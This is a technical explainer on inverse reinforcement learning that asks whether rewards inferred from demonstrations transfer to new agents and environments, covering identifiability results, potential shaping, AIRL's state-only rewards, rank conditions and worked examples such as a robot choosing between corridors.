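# Do learned reward functions transfer to new agents and environments, and what do transfer tests show about the values recovered?

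## What it means to learn a reward and carry it elsewhere

A reward function is a rule that gives a numerical score to states, actions or transitions. Some fields use a cost function instead, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) observes the behaviour of a person or agent, called the demonstrator, and infers a reward that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two uses for IRL. A machine could acquire a skill from a demonstrator, and a scientist could find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

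An engineer who wants a car to drive well needs a reward that produces good driving, including on roads with no demonstrations, while a scientist who wants to know what drivers care about needs the drivers' actual reward. Much of the interest in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) comes from the hope that one inferred reward can serve both purposes. Researchers usually test this by giving the reward to a new agent, or using it in a new environment, and observing the resulting behaviour.

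### A robot, two corridors and a charger

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a storeroom to its charger. Its *states* are the places it can stand, and its *actions* are the moves it can make in each place. Two corridors lead to the charger. The left one takes three moves and the right one five. The robot chooses a corridor while in the storeroom and can then only move forward. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Here every move succeeds, though on a wet floor one move in ten might leave the robot where it was. The reward is 10 for the move that reaches the charger and 0 for any other.

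A *policy* is a rule that says how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each of them earns and gives later rewards less weight. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the total is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the left corridor has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the right one 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return, so in this building it goes left. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definitions. A Markov decision process, the standard formal model in this field, consists of states, actions, dynamics, a distribution over starting states, a reward and a discount factor.

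*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines classical IRL as a problem in which the learner knows every part of the decision process except the reward. The learner also has a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. For the delivery robot, these might be a hundred trips down the left corridor, and the learner has to work out what reward made those trips worth taking.

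### Two models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal. A single trip to the left then shows that the left corridor's return is at least as high as the right's, and a hundred more trips add no information. Arora and Doshi point to a degenerate case that Ng and Russell noticed early: a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Assuming optimality also leaves no room for mistakes, so one absent-minded trip to the right would rule out the 10-point reward completely.

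Most recent work assumes an *entropy-regularised* demonstrator instead, one that trades reward against randomness. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. Its policy has a simple form:

probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect after taking a in s, future randomness bonuses included, and β sets how sharply it favours the better action. The robot has a real choice only in the storeroom, so its two Q values are just the returns of the two corridors, 8.1 and about 6.6. With β = 1 it goes left on about 82% of trips. As β grows the robot approaches the optimal policy, and as β shrinks towards zero its choice approaches a coin toss. (Skalse and colleagues also treat a close relative,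 the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which applies the same exponential rule to ordinary optimal values with no bonus for later randomness.)

Under this model, a trip to the right is unlikely but doesn't rule out the reward. Gleave and Toyer give that as the reason the model suits people, who often fall short of optimal behaviour in complicated tasks. The learner can also use the frequencies. If it knows β, it can infer from a split of 82 to 18 that the two returns differ by about 1.5. But it can't infer from the same split why the left corridor is worth 1.5 more. The reason could be the early arrival or something about the corridor itself.

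### Why a reward should travel better than a policy

The main reason to infer a reward is to use it in new settings. If a robot only has to make the same trips in the same building, there is little reason to infer one, since copying the policy would do. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, leaves the reward as it was. But such a change is likely to make a learned policy unusable, as Russell argued in 1998 according to Arora and Doshi, because there is no straightforward way to revise the policy.

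Suppose someone locks a door halfway down the left corridor. A robot with the copied policy still goes left, stops at the door and stays there, for a return of zero. Someone who has the reward can optimise it again with the door taken into account, and the robot will then go right and collect 6.6. The old policy was computed from both the reward and the dynamics, and the locked door changed the dynamics.

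*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about people. When a city shuts a train line, its commuters take new routes, and records of their old routes do not show which ones. But each commuter still weighs speed, cost and crowding in the same way, so a planner who had learned those weights could work out the new routes. In the paper's formal set-up, the source environment, where the demonstrations come from, and the target environment, where the learned reward will be used, share states, actions, rewards and starting distribution. The dynamics and the discount factor may differ.

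Copying a demonstrator can fail even when nothing blocks the route. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where following a demonstrator's exact path is useless because the traffic is different each time. One baseline in their experiments copies crudely, repeating the demonstrator's action in any state that appears in the record and picking a random action in any other state.

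The argument holds for the demonstrator's *true* reward, but an IRL algorithm delivers an estimate that fits the demonstrations, and the estimate need not have the same advantages. Arora and Doshi remark that a learned reward would probably just need extending to any new states in the target environment. That is difficult because the demonstrations contain no direct evidence about states the demonstrator never visited. A reward built as a weighted sum of known features (speed, distance to the kerb, whether there has been a collision) extends automatically, provided that the features mean the same thing in the new setting. There is no such assurance for a free-form table or a neural network. Abbeel and Ng call the superiority of the reward a "presupposition" of reinforcement learning, and Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement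 Learning*, write only that a reward can "in principle" transfer.

### How a transfer test runs

A transfer test checks whether an estimated reward carries over to a new agent or environment, as argued. The details vary widely, but the procedure has five steps.

1. Infer a reward from demonstrations in the source environment.
2. Freeze it, so that nothing that happens later can adjust it.
3. Change something: the environment, the agent or the way the agent learns.
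4. Optimise again, by training or planning a new policy on the frozen reward alone.
5. Score the behaviour that results.

Scoring is easy to arrange in simulations because the demonstrator is usually a program. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trained their demonstrators on a known reward, hid it from the IRL algorithm, and used this *ground-truth reward* for scoring in the last step. They also ran two comparisons to help interpret the scores. In one, they put a policy copied from the source straight into the target. If the copy does well there, the change was too mild to require transferring a reward. In the other, they trained an agent in the target on the ground-truth reward, which gives a rough ceiling. With human demonstrators, the ground truth is unknown, so the experimenter has to find another way to score the result.

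The natural score is *regret*, the ground-truth return lost by acting on the learned reward:

regret = (return of the policy that is optimal for the true reward) − (return of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward)

Both policies act in the target environment, and both returns are measured with the true reward. In the building with the locked door, a learned reward that leads the robot back into the left corridor has a regret of 6.6. Arora and Doshi explain why loss of value is a better measure than comparing rewards or policies directly. Two rewards can differ in every entry and still lead to the same optimal policy, for instance when one is double the other. Policies can also agree in every state except the one that decides whether the task succeeds.

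With several targets, the experimenter must also decide how to combine the scores. Villin and colleagues take the worst regret in a set of environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) divides each loss by the best achievable value, then averages over 100 randomly generated pairs of dynamics and discount factor. An average can hide severe failures in a few environments, while a worst-case score can depend on a single unusual one. The scores also depend on how difficult the targets are. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the targets are perturbed copies of a base environment, and the experimenter chooses how large the perturbations may be.

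*BC-IRL* (2023), a study of rewards for reaching tasks, ran the fourth step in two ways. It trained a new policy from scratch using only the frozen reward, and it also transferred the source policy and used the reward to fine-tune it. The fine-tuned policy did slightly better on a hard set of new starting positions, but the results were otherwise similar. Only training from scratch isolates the reward, because a policy that can already do most of the task can succeed with a reward that could not have trained a new policy.

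### What the experimenter can change

*Layout* is the most intuitive thing to change. Fu and colleagues moved the walls of a small maze between training and test, so an agent that had learned to go around on the left had to go around on the right. Formally, this is a change of dynamics, because the same move from the same spot can now lead somewhere else.

The *dynamics* can also change while the map stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* varies how often a move goes in the intended direction. It also varies the *discount factor*, which can change what is optimal even though the world and the reward stay the same. For example, an impatient agent stops at a small prize that a patient agent walks past to reach a large one further on.

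The *agent's body* can change too. Fu and colleagues took a simulated four-legged "ant", then shrank and disabled two of its front legs, so that it needed a new gait. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats such changes to the agent separately from changes to its surroundings, and in both cases keeps the goal and the number of action dimensions fixed. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) goes further, using a reward model learned from demonstrations by one make of robot arm to score a demonstration by another. It also teaches an agent to close a window using a reward model trained on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer. This stretches the idea of transfer, because the goal is new.

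Changing the learning algorithm or its random seed looks like the mildest change. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) studies rewards learned from human preferences between short clips of behaviour. While the reward is being learned, an agent trains on it and supplies the clips. The paper tests the finished reward by *relearning*, which means discarding that agent and training a new, randomly initialised one on the reward. The new agent may still fail to learn the behaviour that the old one displayed, even though the world, body and task stay the same.

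The common factor in these cases is probably which states the agent encounters. An experimenter can change these directly by moving the starting point. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats that as the harmless case, since a policy that is optimal from every state remains optimal wherever it starts. The other changes affect the states indirectly. A rerouted robot, a limping ant and a beginner that is still exploring all reach states that the demonstrator seldom or never visited. Gleave and Toyer note that rewards that fit the same demonstrations may differ only in those states.

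### Fit, transfer and recovery

People who report that an algorithm "learned the reward" may mean that the reward reproduces the demonstrations in the source, that it produces good behaviour in the target, or that it is the demonstrator's own objective. The robot example shows how much these claims can differ.

Suppose the robot is optimal and its true reward is 10 points for reaching the charger. One learned reward gives a point for every time step in the left corridor. It reproduces the demonstrations perfectly, since going left is optimal under it. But when the door is locked, the robot walks up to it and stands there, earning a point at every step and never reaching the charger. Another learned reward gives 10 points for entering the room that contains the charger in the demonstrations. It also reproduces the demonstrations, and when the door is locked it leads the robot down the right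 corridor, as the true reward would. It is still the wrong objective. If the charger were moved to another room, the robot would still go to the original one, and a test that only locked doors would not reveal this error.

Abbeel and Ng built an algorithm around the gap between good performance and a correct reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w whose length is at most 1. For any policy one can compute the vector μ of expected discounted feature totals: so much time in the middle lane, so many collisions. The policy's return is then w · μ. If a learned policy's totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two returns satisfy

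|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ε

for every admissible w. The learner therefore performs almost as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, without anyone finding out what the standard is. Abbeel and Ng say openly that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. Their guarantee also stays at home. Once the dynamics change, the demonstrator's old feature totals may be out of reach, or no longer worth matching.

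Good behaviour in the target is always relative to a set of targets, which is why Villin and colleagues write the set into their score. A claim to have found the demonstrator's own objective needs a qualification of another kind, because some differences between rewards are harmless. Doubling every score leaves the optimal policy as it was. So does *potential shaping*, which takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (zero to states where the task ends) and forms a new reward:

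R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. A reward is *identifiable* when unlimited data would fix it up to a stated list of such changes. Which changes belong on the list depends on what will happen to the reward afterwards, since shaping that is harmless in the source can mislead an agent once the dynamics are different.

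## What demonstrations in one environment leave undetermined

If two rewards lead a demonstrator to behave identically, no number of demonstrations can show which one the demonstrator has. Skalse and colleagues work out when this matters by modelling a data source as a function that maps a reward to the unlimited data a demonstrator with that reward would produce. Rewards that give the same data form a class. An algorithm that fits the data perfectly will find some member of the true reward's class, but the data provide no basis for choosing one member over another.

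The use of a reward can be modeled as a function from rewards to results. For example, when someone wants an optimal policy, the function takes a reward and returns a policy. The use is safe if every reward the algorithm could have found gives the same result.

### Which rewards fit the same demonstrations

Take an optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action at least some of the time. (If some optimal actions might never appear, the all-zero reward would fit again.) Unlimited data from this demonstrator show which actions are optimal in each state, and nothing more. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward r′ fits if and only if one can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state so that

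E[r′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. E stands for the average over next states s′ under the source dynamics. Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under r′, so the condition only requires that the right actions come out on top. It puts no limit on the margin. A wrong turn might cost a hundredth of a point or a million.

An entropy-regularised demonstrator gives away more, through the frequencies of its actions. If the learner knows β, even doubling the reward would show up in the data. The class shrinks to the rewards that one can reach from the true one by two operations. One is potential shaping. The other, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, changes the rewards for different outcomes of the same action while keeping their average:

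E[r′(s, a, s′)] = E[r(s, a, s′)]

Suppose a robot's move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise fails, leaving the robot where it was. Adding 1 to the reward for success and subtracting 9 from the reward for failure leaves the average reward unchanged. A transition that never happens in the source environment has no weight in the average, so its reward can take any value.

Neither redistribution nor shaping changes the demonstrator's behaviour in the source environment. Redistribution does not change the expected return of any action. Shaping lowers the return of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between their returns stay the same. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves the same class of reward functions undetermined.

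These results assume that the data show the demonstrator's policy in every state, but recorded trips show it only in the states the demonstrator visits. An entropy-regularised demonstrator eventually tries every action, so the data miss only unreachable states. An optimal demonstrator may leave whole regions unvisited, and the rewards there could take any values that don't make it worthwhile to go there.

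This ambiguity is harmless if the goal is an optimal policy in the source environment, because all the rewards in either class have the same optimal actions wherever the demonstrator goes. It becomes a problem when the dynamics change. Each class is defined in terms of the source dynamics, so rewards in the same class may have different optimal actions under the new dynamics.

### A choice between two rooms

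The problem arises even in a very small environment. An agent starts in state s0 and has two actions, L, which leads to room x, and R, which leads to room y. Both rooms are absorbing, meaning the agent stays there for good and makes no further choices. The true reward is 1 for each step spent in y and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The value of a state, V, is the highest return available from it. In state y this is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and in state x it is 0. From s0, action R gives no immediate reward and leads to y one step later, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Action L has a return of 0. So V(s0) = 9, and the demonstrator goes right.

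A different reward, the *advantage*, is the return of an action minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it. For L at s0 this is 0 − 9 = −9. For R at s0 and for every step in either room it is 0, so an agent with this reward also goes right. An entropy-regularised demonstrator with β = 1 chooses L about once in 8,100 attempts under either reward, because the gap between the two actions is 9 in both cases. The advantage reward therefore reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, although it gives no points for being in y, which is the only thing the demonstrator wanted.

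Suppose we now swap the destinations, so that L leads to y and R to x. An agent trained on the advantage reward still chooses R, because that reward still subtracts 9 points for L. The agent ends up in x and earns 0, when it could have earned 9 by choosing L.

Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) can find exactly this reward. AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from a learner's, while training the learner to make them harder to tell apart. The classifier contains a scoring function that serves as the learned reward. Fu and colleagues show that if this function can depend freely on states and actions, it ends training equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which is the entropy-regularised form of the advantage. They call such a reward "entangled" because its value for each action depends on what the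 optimal policy does in the source environment.

### The same shaping, written differently

The advantage reward is the true reward plus potential shaping, with the value function V as the potential Φ. Writing r for the reward, to keep it apart from the action R:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + 0.9 · V(s′) − V(s)

For L in the source this is 0 + 0 − 9 = −9, and for R it is 0 + 9 − 9 = 0, as before. But unlike the table of advantages, the formula takes the next state as an input. After the swap, L leads to y, so the formula gives 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 for L and −9 for R. An agent trained on it would choose L and collect the full 9.

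| Transition | When it can happen | True reward | Advantage, stored by state and action | Shaped reward, with next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, L, x | before the swap | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| s0, R, y | before the swap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x, stay, x | always | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y, stay, y | always | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s0, L, y | after the swap | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| s0, R, x | after the swap | 0 | 0 | −9 |

The failure occurred because the table stored the shaped reward by action alone. The −9 applied to going to x, but the table still assigned it to L after L led somewhere else. Shaping itself was not the cause. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics, provided that the discount factor stays the same.

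Learning rewards on full transitions isn't enough, because the last two rows of the table describe transitions that never happen in the source. The two learned rewards agree on every transition the demonstrator could produce and differ only on those two rows. A third reward could put −1,000 on the move from s0 to y by L and fit the demonstrations equally well. Which of these rewards an algorithm returns depends on how it assigns values to transitions it never observes, not on the demonstrations.

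### Theorem 4.2

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this as their Theorem 4.2. The theorem covers any true reward, any source and target dynamics, and any choice of one number for each state-action pair. In every case, there is a reward that belongs to the true reward's class in the source and whose expected value in the target equals the chosen number for every state-action pair whose dynamics have changed.

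For each such state and action, the proof uses two linear equations whose unknowns are the rewards for the possible next states. The first sets the average of these rewards under the source probabilities equal to the true average, and the second sets their average under the target probabilities equal to the chosen number. The two lists of probabilities differ and each sums to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other, and the equations always have a solution.

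The theorem holds even without impossible transitions. On the earlier floor, where one move in ten fails, a true reward of 1 for a successful move and 0 for a slip averages 0.9. In the target the floor is wetter and two moves in ten fail, so the true average is 0.8. A learned reward of 11.8 for success and −97.2 for a slip also averages 0.9 in the source. In the target it averages −10, and an agent trained on it would try hard to avoid moving.

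Skalse and colleagues conclude that the learned reward is "essentially unconstrained" in the target environment if the dynamics differ in enough states. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result as a lemma and interprets it the same way. The lemma covers any data computable from an agent's Q values, including the policies of all the demonstrators described so far.

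The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a given algorithm will return one of the bad rewards. It also doesn't limit how large the rewards may be. If moves succeed 89% of the time in the target instead of 80%, then an average of −10 requires rewards of about 110 and −980. An algorithm that prefers small rewards would probably not find these, so very slight changes in the probabilities may be less dangerous in practice than the theorem allows. This reasoning doesn't apply to the swapped rooms, where the bad reward contains nothing larger than 9.

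Other kinds of data leave less of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person compares short clips of behaviour and their errors follow a known pattern, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of each transition that can occur. That would be enough for the wet floor, where successes and slips both occur in the source environment, but it would not help with the swapped rooms.

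Theorem 4.2 also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute across next states, and the theorem no longer applies. This restriction doesn't prevent the failure in the swapped rooms, because the advantage reward is also a function of the state and action. In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so a reward defined on them can still include shaping that depends on the next state.

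Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure exactly how much freedom remains in this case. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s for an entropy-regularised demonstrator. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

is a reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function (with the bonus for randomness included). Every reward that fits has this form, so there is one free number per state. The two-room example has four state-action pairs and therefore four rewards to find. The data supply a single number, the frequency of L, which leaves three free numbers for three states. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the advantage reward, and setting v to the true values gives the true reward. As Cao and colleagues put it, the difficulty is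 to separate immediate rewards from future ones, since the demonstrator's choices depend only on their sum.

### Rewards that depend on the state alone

Fu and colleagues propose a stronger restriction. If the true reward depends only on the current state, the learned reward should too. A state-only reward can't score L and R differently at s0, so the advantage reward is ruled out. Under the learned reward, the preference for R has to come from what the rooms contain. A gap of 9 between the two actions means y is worth 10 more than x, which is 1 more per step. After the swap, an agent with this reward goes left.

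Fu and colleagues want the learned reward to be *disentangled*, which means that it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a stated set. Their Theorem 5.1 gives conditions for this when the demonstrator is entropy-regularised. Suppose that r(s) is the true reward and that another state-only reward r′(s) produces the same policy in the source. The two must then differ by a shaping term:

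r′(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s′)] − f(s)

for some function f of the state, and this has to hold for every action. Nothing on the left depends on the action, so the average of f over next states must be the same whichever action the agent takes. If L leads to x and R leads to y, then f(x) = f(y).

The *decomposability condition* extends this equality to the whole environment by requiring that all states be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. Under this condition, f is the same everywhere, and r′ equals r plus a constant. If the agent cannot end the episode early, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the optimal policy under any dynamics, so the learned reward transfers to every environment with the same states.

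The two-room environment does not satisfy the condition. States x and y are linked through s0, but no state leads to s0, so s0 is linked to neither of them. The demonstrations therefore leave its reward undetermined, even if the learner considers only state-only rewards. Suppose the learner settles on 5 points per step at s0. The demonstrator always leaves s0 after one step and gets those 5 points whichever action it takes, so they don't affect its choice. They don't affect the choice after the swap either. But if L leaves the agent at s0 in the target environment, staying there for ever is worth 50 under the learned reward, while going to y is worth 5 + 9 = 14. The agent therefore stays at s0 and earns no true reward. If the demonstrator had been able to wait at s0 in the source environment, s0 would have been linked to the other two states, and the learner could have inferred its reward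 from how often the demonstrator waited.

Environments with a fixed cycle leave the reward undetermined in a similar way. Cao and colleagues describe the general case, and one example would be a worker who always alternates between day and night shifts. Adding c to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting c/γ from every night-time state does not affect the worker's choices, because the two changes cancel over each pair of shifts. They would no longer cancel in a new job that allows two day shifts in a row.

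To put the restriction into practice, Fu and colleagues split AIRL's scoring function into two parts:

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

h is meant to absorb the shaping, and the algorithm keeps only g as the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, and training reaches its optimum, then g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant.

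Their Theorem 5.2 states the converse, that a reward that is disentangled under all dynamics must be state-only. This is true for rewards on states and actions. If L and R both lead to y, for example, the two actions are equally good under the true reward, but the advantage reward still penalises L. However, the theorem as stated also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and for these its claim is too strong. The shaped reward in the last column of the table depends on the next state, yet by the 1999 result it preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics. State-only rewards are therefore not the only ones that could transfer, but they are useful because the source data can determine them.

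### What the source dynamics have to be like

The proof of Theorem 5.1 infers equal values of f from equal averages of f, which is invalid when outcomes are random. Suppose one action leads to x or z with equal probability and another always leads to y. If f is 0, 1 and 2 at x, y and z, both actions give an average of 1, although the three states are linked and f is not constant. Cao and colleagues add that the definition of a link is unclear about the role of actions. In their extreme example, the environment has only one action and any state can lead to any other, so all states are linked. But the demonstrator never makes a choice, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward.

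Cao and colleagues replace the condition with a necessary and sufficient one. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected next value, from each state, does not depend on the action. If the dynamics are deterministic, this condition reduces to linking, provided that one defines links through a choice of actions. The same is true if each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states. So the result of Fu and colleagues is sound for a deterministic maze, but needs a further check where outcomes are random.

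Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that decomposability is too restrictive and hard to verify, and put a condition on a matrix in its place. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, averaged over the actions of the optimal policy. Let I be the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. The condition is

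rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. Since every row of P sums to 1, the rank of P − I is at most |S| − 1, and the condition requires it to equal |S| − 1. Zhang and colleagues claim that this condition is necessary and sufficient for recovering a state-only reward up to a constant as γ approaches 1. They also argue that large environments nearly always meet it. If each row of P is drawn uniformly at random from all possible probability distributions, the probability that the condition holds approaches 1 as the number of states grows. They extend the argument to environments with a limited number of obstacles, and infer that poor transfer must come from the training algorithms used within AIRL.

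There are reasons to doubt this. In a random draw of that kind, every state can lead to every other in one step, whereas an agent in a maze can move only to neighbouring cells. More seriously, the single-action environment of Cao and colleagues meets the rank condition, yet behaviour in it gives no information about the reward, so the condition can't be sufficient. The proof writes the difference between the two rewards as (γP − I)f and then solves for f as though that difference were zero, so it assumes what it needs to show.

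*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier statement of the same condition, and an example in it also casts doubt on whether the condition is necessary. The example is the two-room environment with an option to wait, where a middle state leads to each of two absorbing states, and back to itself, with probability one third. All the states are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of 2, and the paper concludes that AIRL cannot recover a disentangled reward. Whether the reward is identifiable depends on which actions produce these probabilities. If the demonstrator picks at random among three actions with certain outcomes, the deterministic result of Cao and colleagues applies and the reward is identifiable. If the only action has three random outcomes, the demonstrations do not constrain the reward at all. P is the same in both cases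 because it averages over actions, and this averaging removes the comparison between actions, which contains the information about the reward.

The same paper states that nobody can test the rank condition when the dynamics are unknown. This is also true of Cao and colleagues' condition, because testing it requires knowing the transition probabilities of each action.

### When the true reward depends on actions

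All the state-only results assume that the demonstrator doesn't care about actions in themselves, which is often false. Moving takes fuel or effort, for example, and a state-only reward can penalize that only through the states that the moves lead to.

Suppose that taking R in the two-room environment carries a 12-point penalty, perhaps because the door is heavy. Before the swap, going right returns −12 + 9 = −3, so the demonstrator usually goes left, despite preferring to be in y. A state-only learner attributes the 3-point gap in favour of L to the rooms, and infers that x is better than y by a third of a point per step. This learned reward reproduces the demonstrator's choices perfectly. After the swap, an agent with the learned reward takes R to reach x, for a true return of −12. An agent that simply copied the demonstrator's habit of choosing L would get 9, the best available return.

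Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward has to satisfy one equation for each state and action, with only one unknown per state, so many policies fit no state-only reward. A poor fit would suggest that actions matter, but in the heavy-door example the fit is perfect, so it gives no sign that they do. One could add states that record the last action, so that a state-only reward can penalize that action, but Skalse and colleagues caution that the learner may have no data about these states.

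The alternative is to return to rewards on states and actions, which leaves one free number per state. More demonstrations from the same environment won't remove this freedom. But Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations of the same reward under sufficiently different dynamics, or under a second discount factor, can determine the reward up to a constant.

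## When theory guarantees transfer

Observing the same demonstrator in a second environment can answer questions that one environment leaves open. In the heavy door example, an agent in s0 goes left (L) to room x or right (R) to room y. It gets 1 point per step in y and loses 12 points for taking R. In the original environment, R returns 3 points less than L. After the swap, L leads to y, and R returns 21 points less than L, because the agent loses 12 points and also misses the 9 that y is worth from s0.

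Write c for the immediate reward of R minus that of L, and D for the value of y minus the value of x. An entropy-regularised demonstrator reveals the gap between two actions by how often it takes each one, so unlimited data from both environments give two equations:

c + 0.9D = −3

c − 0.9D = −21

The solution is c = −12 and D = 10, which are the true penalty and the true advantage of y.

The reward for a step in s0 is still undetermined because the agent leaves s0 after one step in both environments. A second environment helps determine the reward only where it changes the consequences of the demonstrator's choices.

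### Conditions for exact transfer

In a single environment, the rewards on states and actions that fit the data differ from the true reward by a term v(s) − γE[v(s′)], with one free number per state. A reward that fits two environments must differ from the true one by a term of this form under both dynamics. The remaining ambiguity therefore consists of the pairs of functions v and w that satisfy

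v(s) − γE₁[v(s′)] = w(s) − γE₂[w(s′)]

for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two dynamics. Constant functions always satisfy it. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if nothing else does, and in that case demonstrations from both fix the reward up to a constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) turned this into a matrix calculation. The matrix has a row for each state-action pair, and each environment contributes |S| columns holding the coefficients of v or w in the equation above. Demonstrations from both environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix is 2|S| − 1. A rank of 2|S| is impossible because the constant functions always make one column redundant. In the two-room example, the matrix has six columns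 but only four rows, so its rank can't reach the required five, which is another way to see why the reward of s0 remains undetermined.

Exact transfer is guaranteed only if the reward is identified up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) cite their 2023 proof of this in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The proof applies to any set of target dynamics that includes an environment and all sufficiently small changes to its transition probabilities. Demonstrations from one environment therefore can't guarantee exact transfer, even to environments with only slightly different dynamics, unless the learner restricts the form of the reward.

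A learner that can design the environments needs only a few to recover the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an optimal demonstrator whose full policy the learner sees in every environment it builds. The learner essentially runs a binary search. If it knows the best and worst states, it can offer the demonstrator a choice between any other state and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. The demonstrator's choice shows whether the state's reward lies above or below a fraction p of the way from worst to best, and each new environment halves the range of possible rewards. One environment can test every state at once, so the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the precision. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the base-2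 logarithm is about 17. The method finds the reward up to scale and an additive constant, which an optimal demonstrator's choices cannot determine.

Few experimenters can build arbitrary dynamics, and none can observe a policy exactly. They have a finite set of recordings, from which they can learn a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore define transfer with a tolerance. A learned reward is *ε-transferable* to a set of dynamics if, under every member of the set, the optimal policy for the learned reward earns a true-reward return within ε of the best possible. This shortfall is the regret measured in the transfer tests, except that the returns here include the bonus for randomness.

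### A reward with its sign reversed

Their Example 3.3 shows that the exact conditions can be badly misleading when the fit is only approximate. It has two states (0 and 1), two actions (0 and 1), a discount factor of 0.9 and an entropy-regularised demonstrator with β = 1. Episodes start in either state with equal probability. The true reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0. The learned reward is the negative of this, −1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0.

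In environment A, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so the demonstrator takes each action half the time. It would do the same if the reward were reversed, so the reversed reward fits its behavior perfectly.

In environment B, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount δ. Suppose δ is 0.1. Under the true reward, state 1 is worth about 1.05 more than state 0, so taking action 0 in state 0 is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.05, or about 0.094, less than taking action 1. The demonstrator takes action 1 on only 52.4% of its visits to state 0, compared with 47.6% for an agent with the reversed reward. When the demonstrator's behaviour is scored under the reversed reward, the total loss is about 0.013, so the demonstrator looks nearly optimal for the opposite of its own objective.

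The rank condition holds for A and B whenever δ is above zero, so unlimited data would reveal the error, but finite data may not. Distinguishing 52.4% from 47.6% with 95% reliability takes about 1,200 observed choices in state 0. With δ = 0.01, it takes about 130,000.

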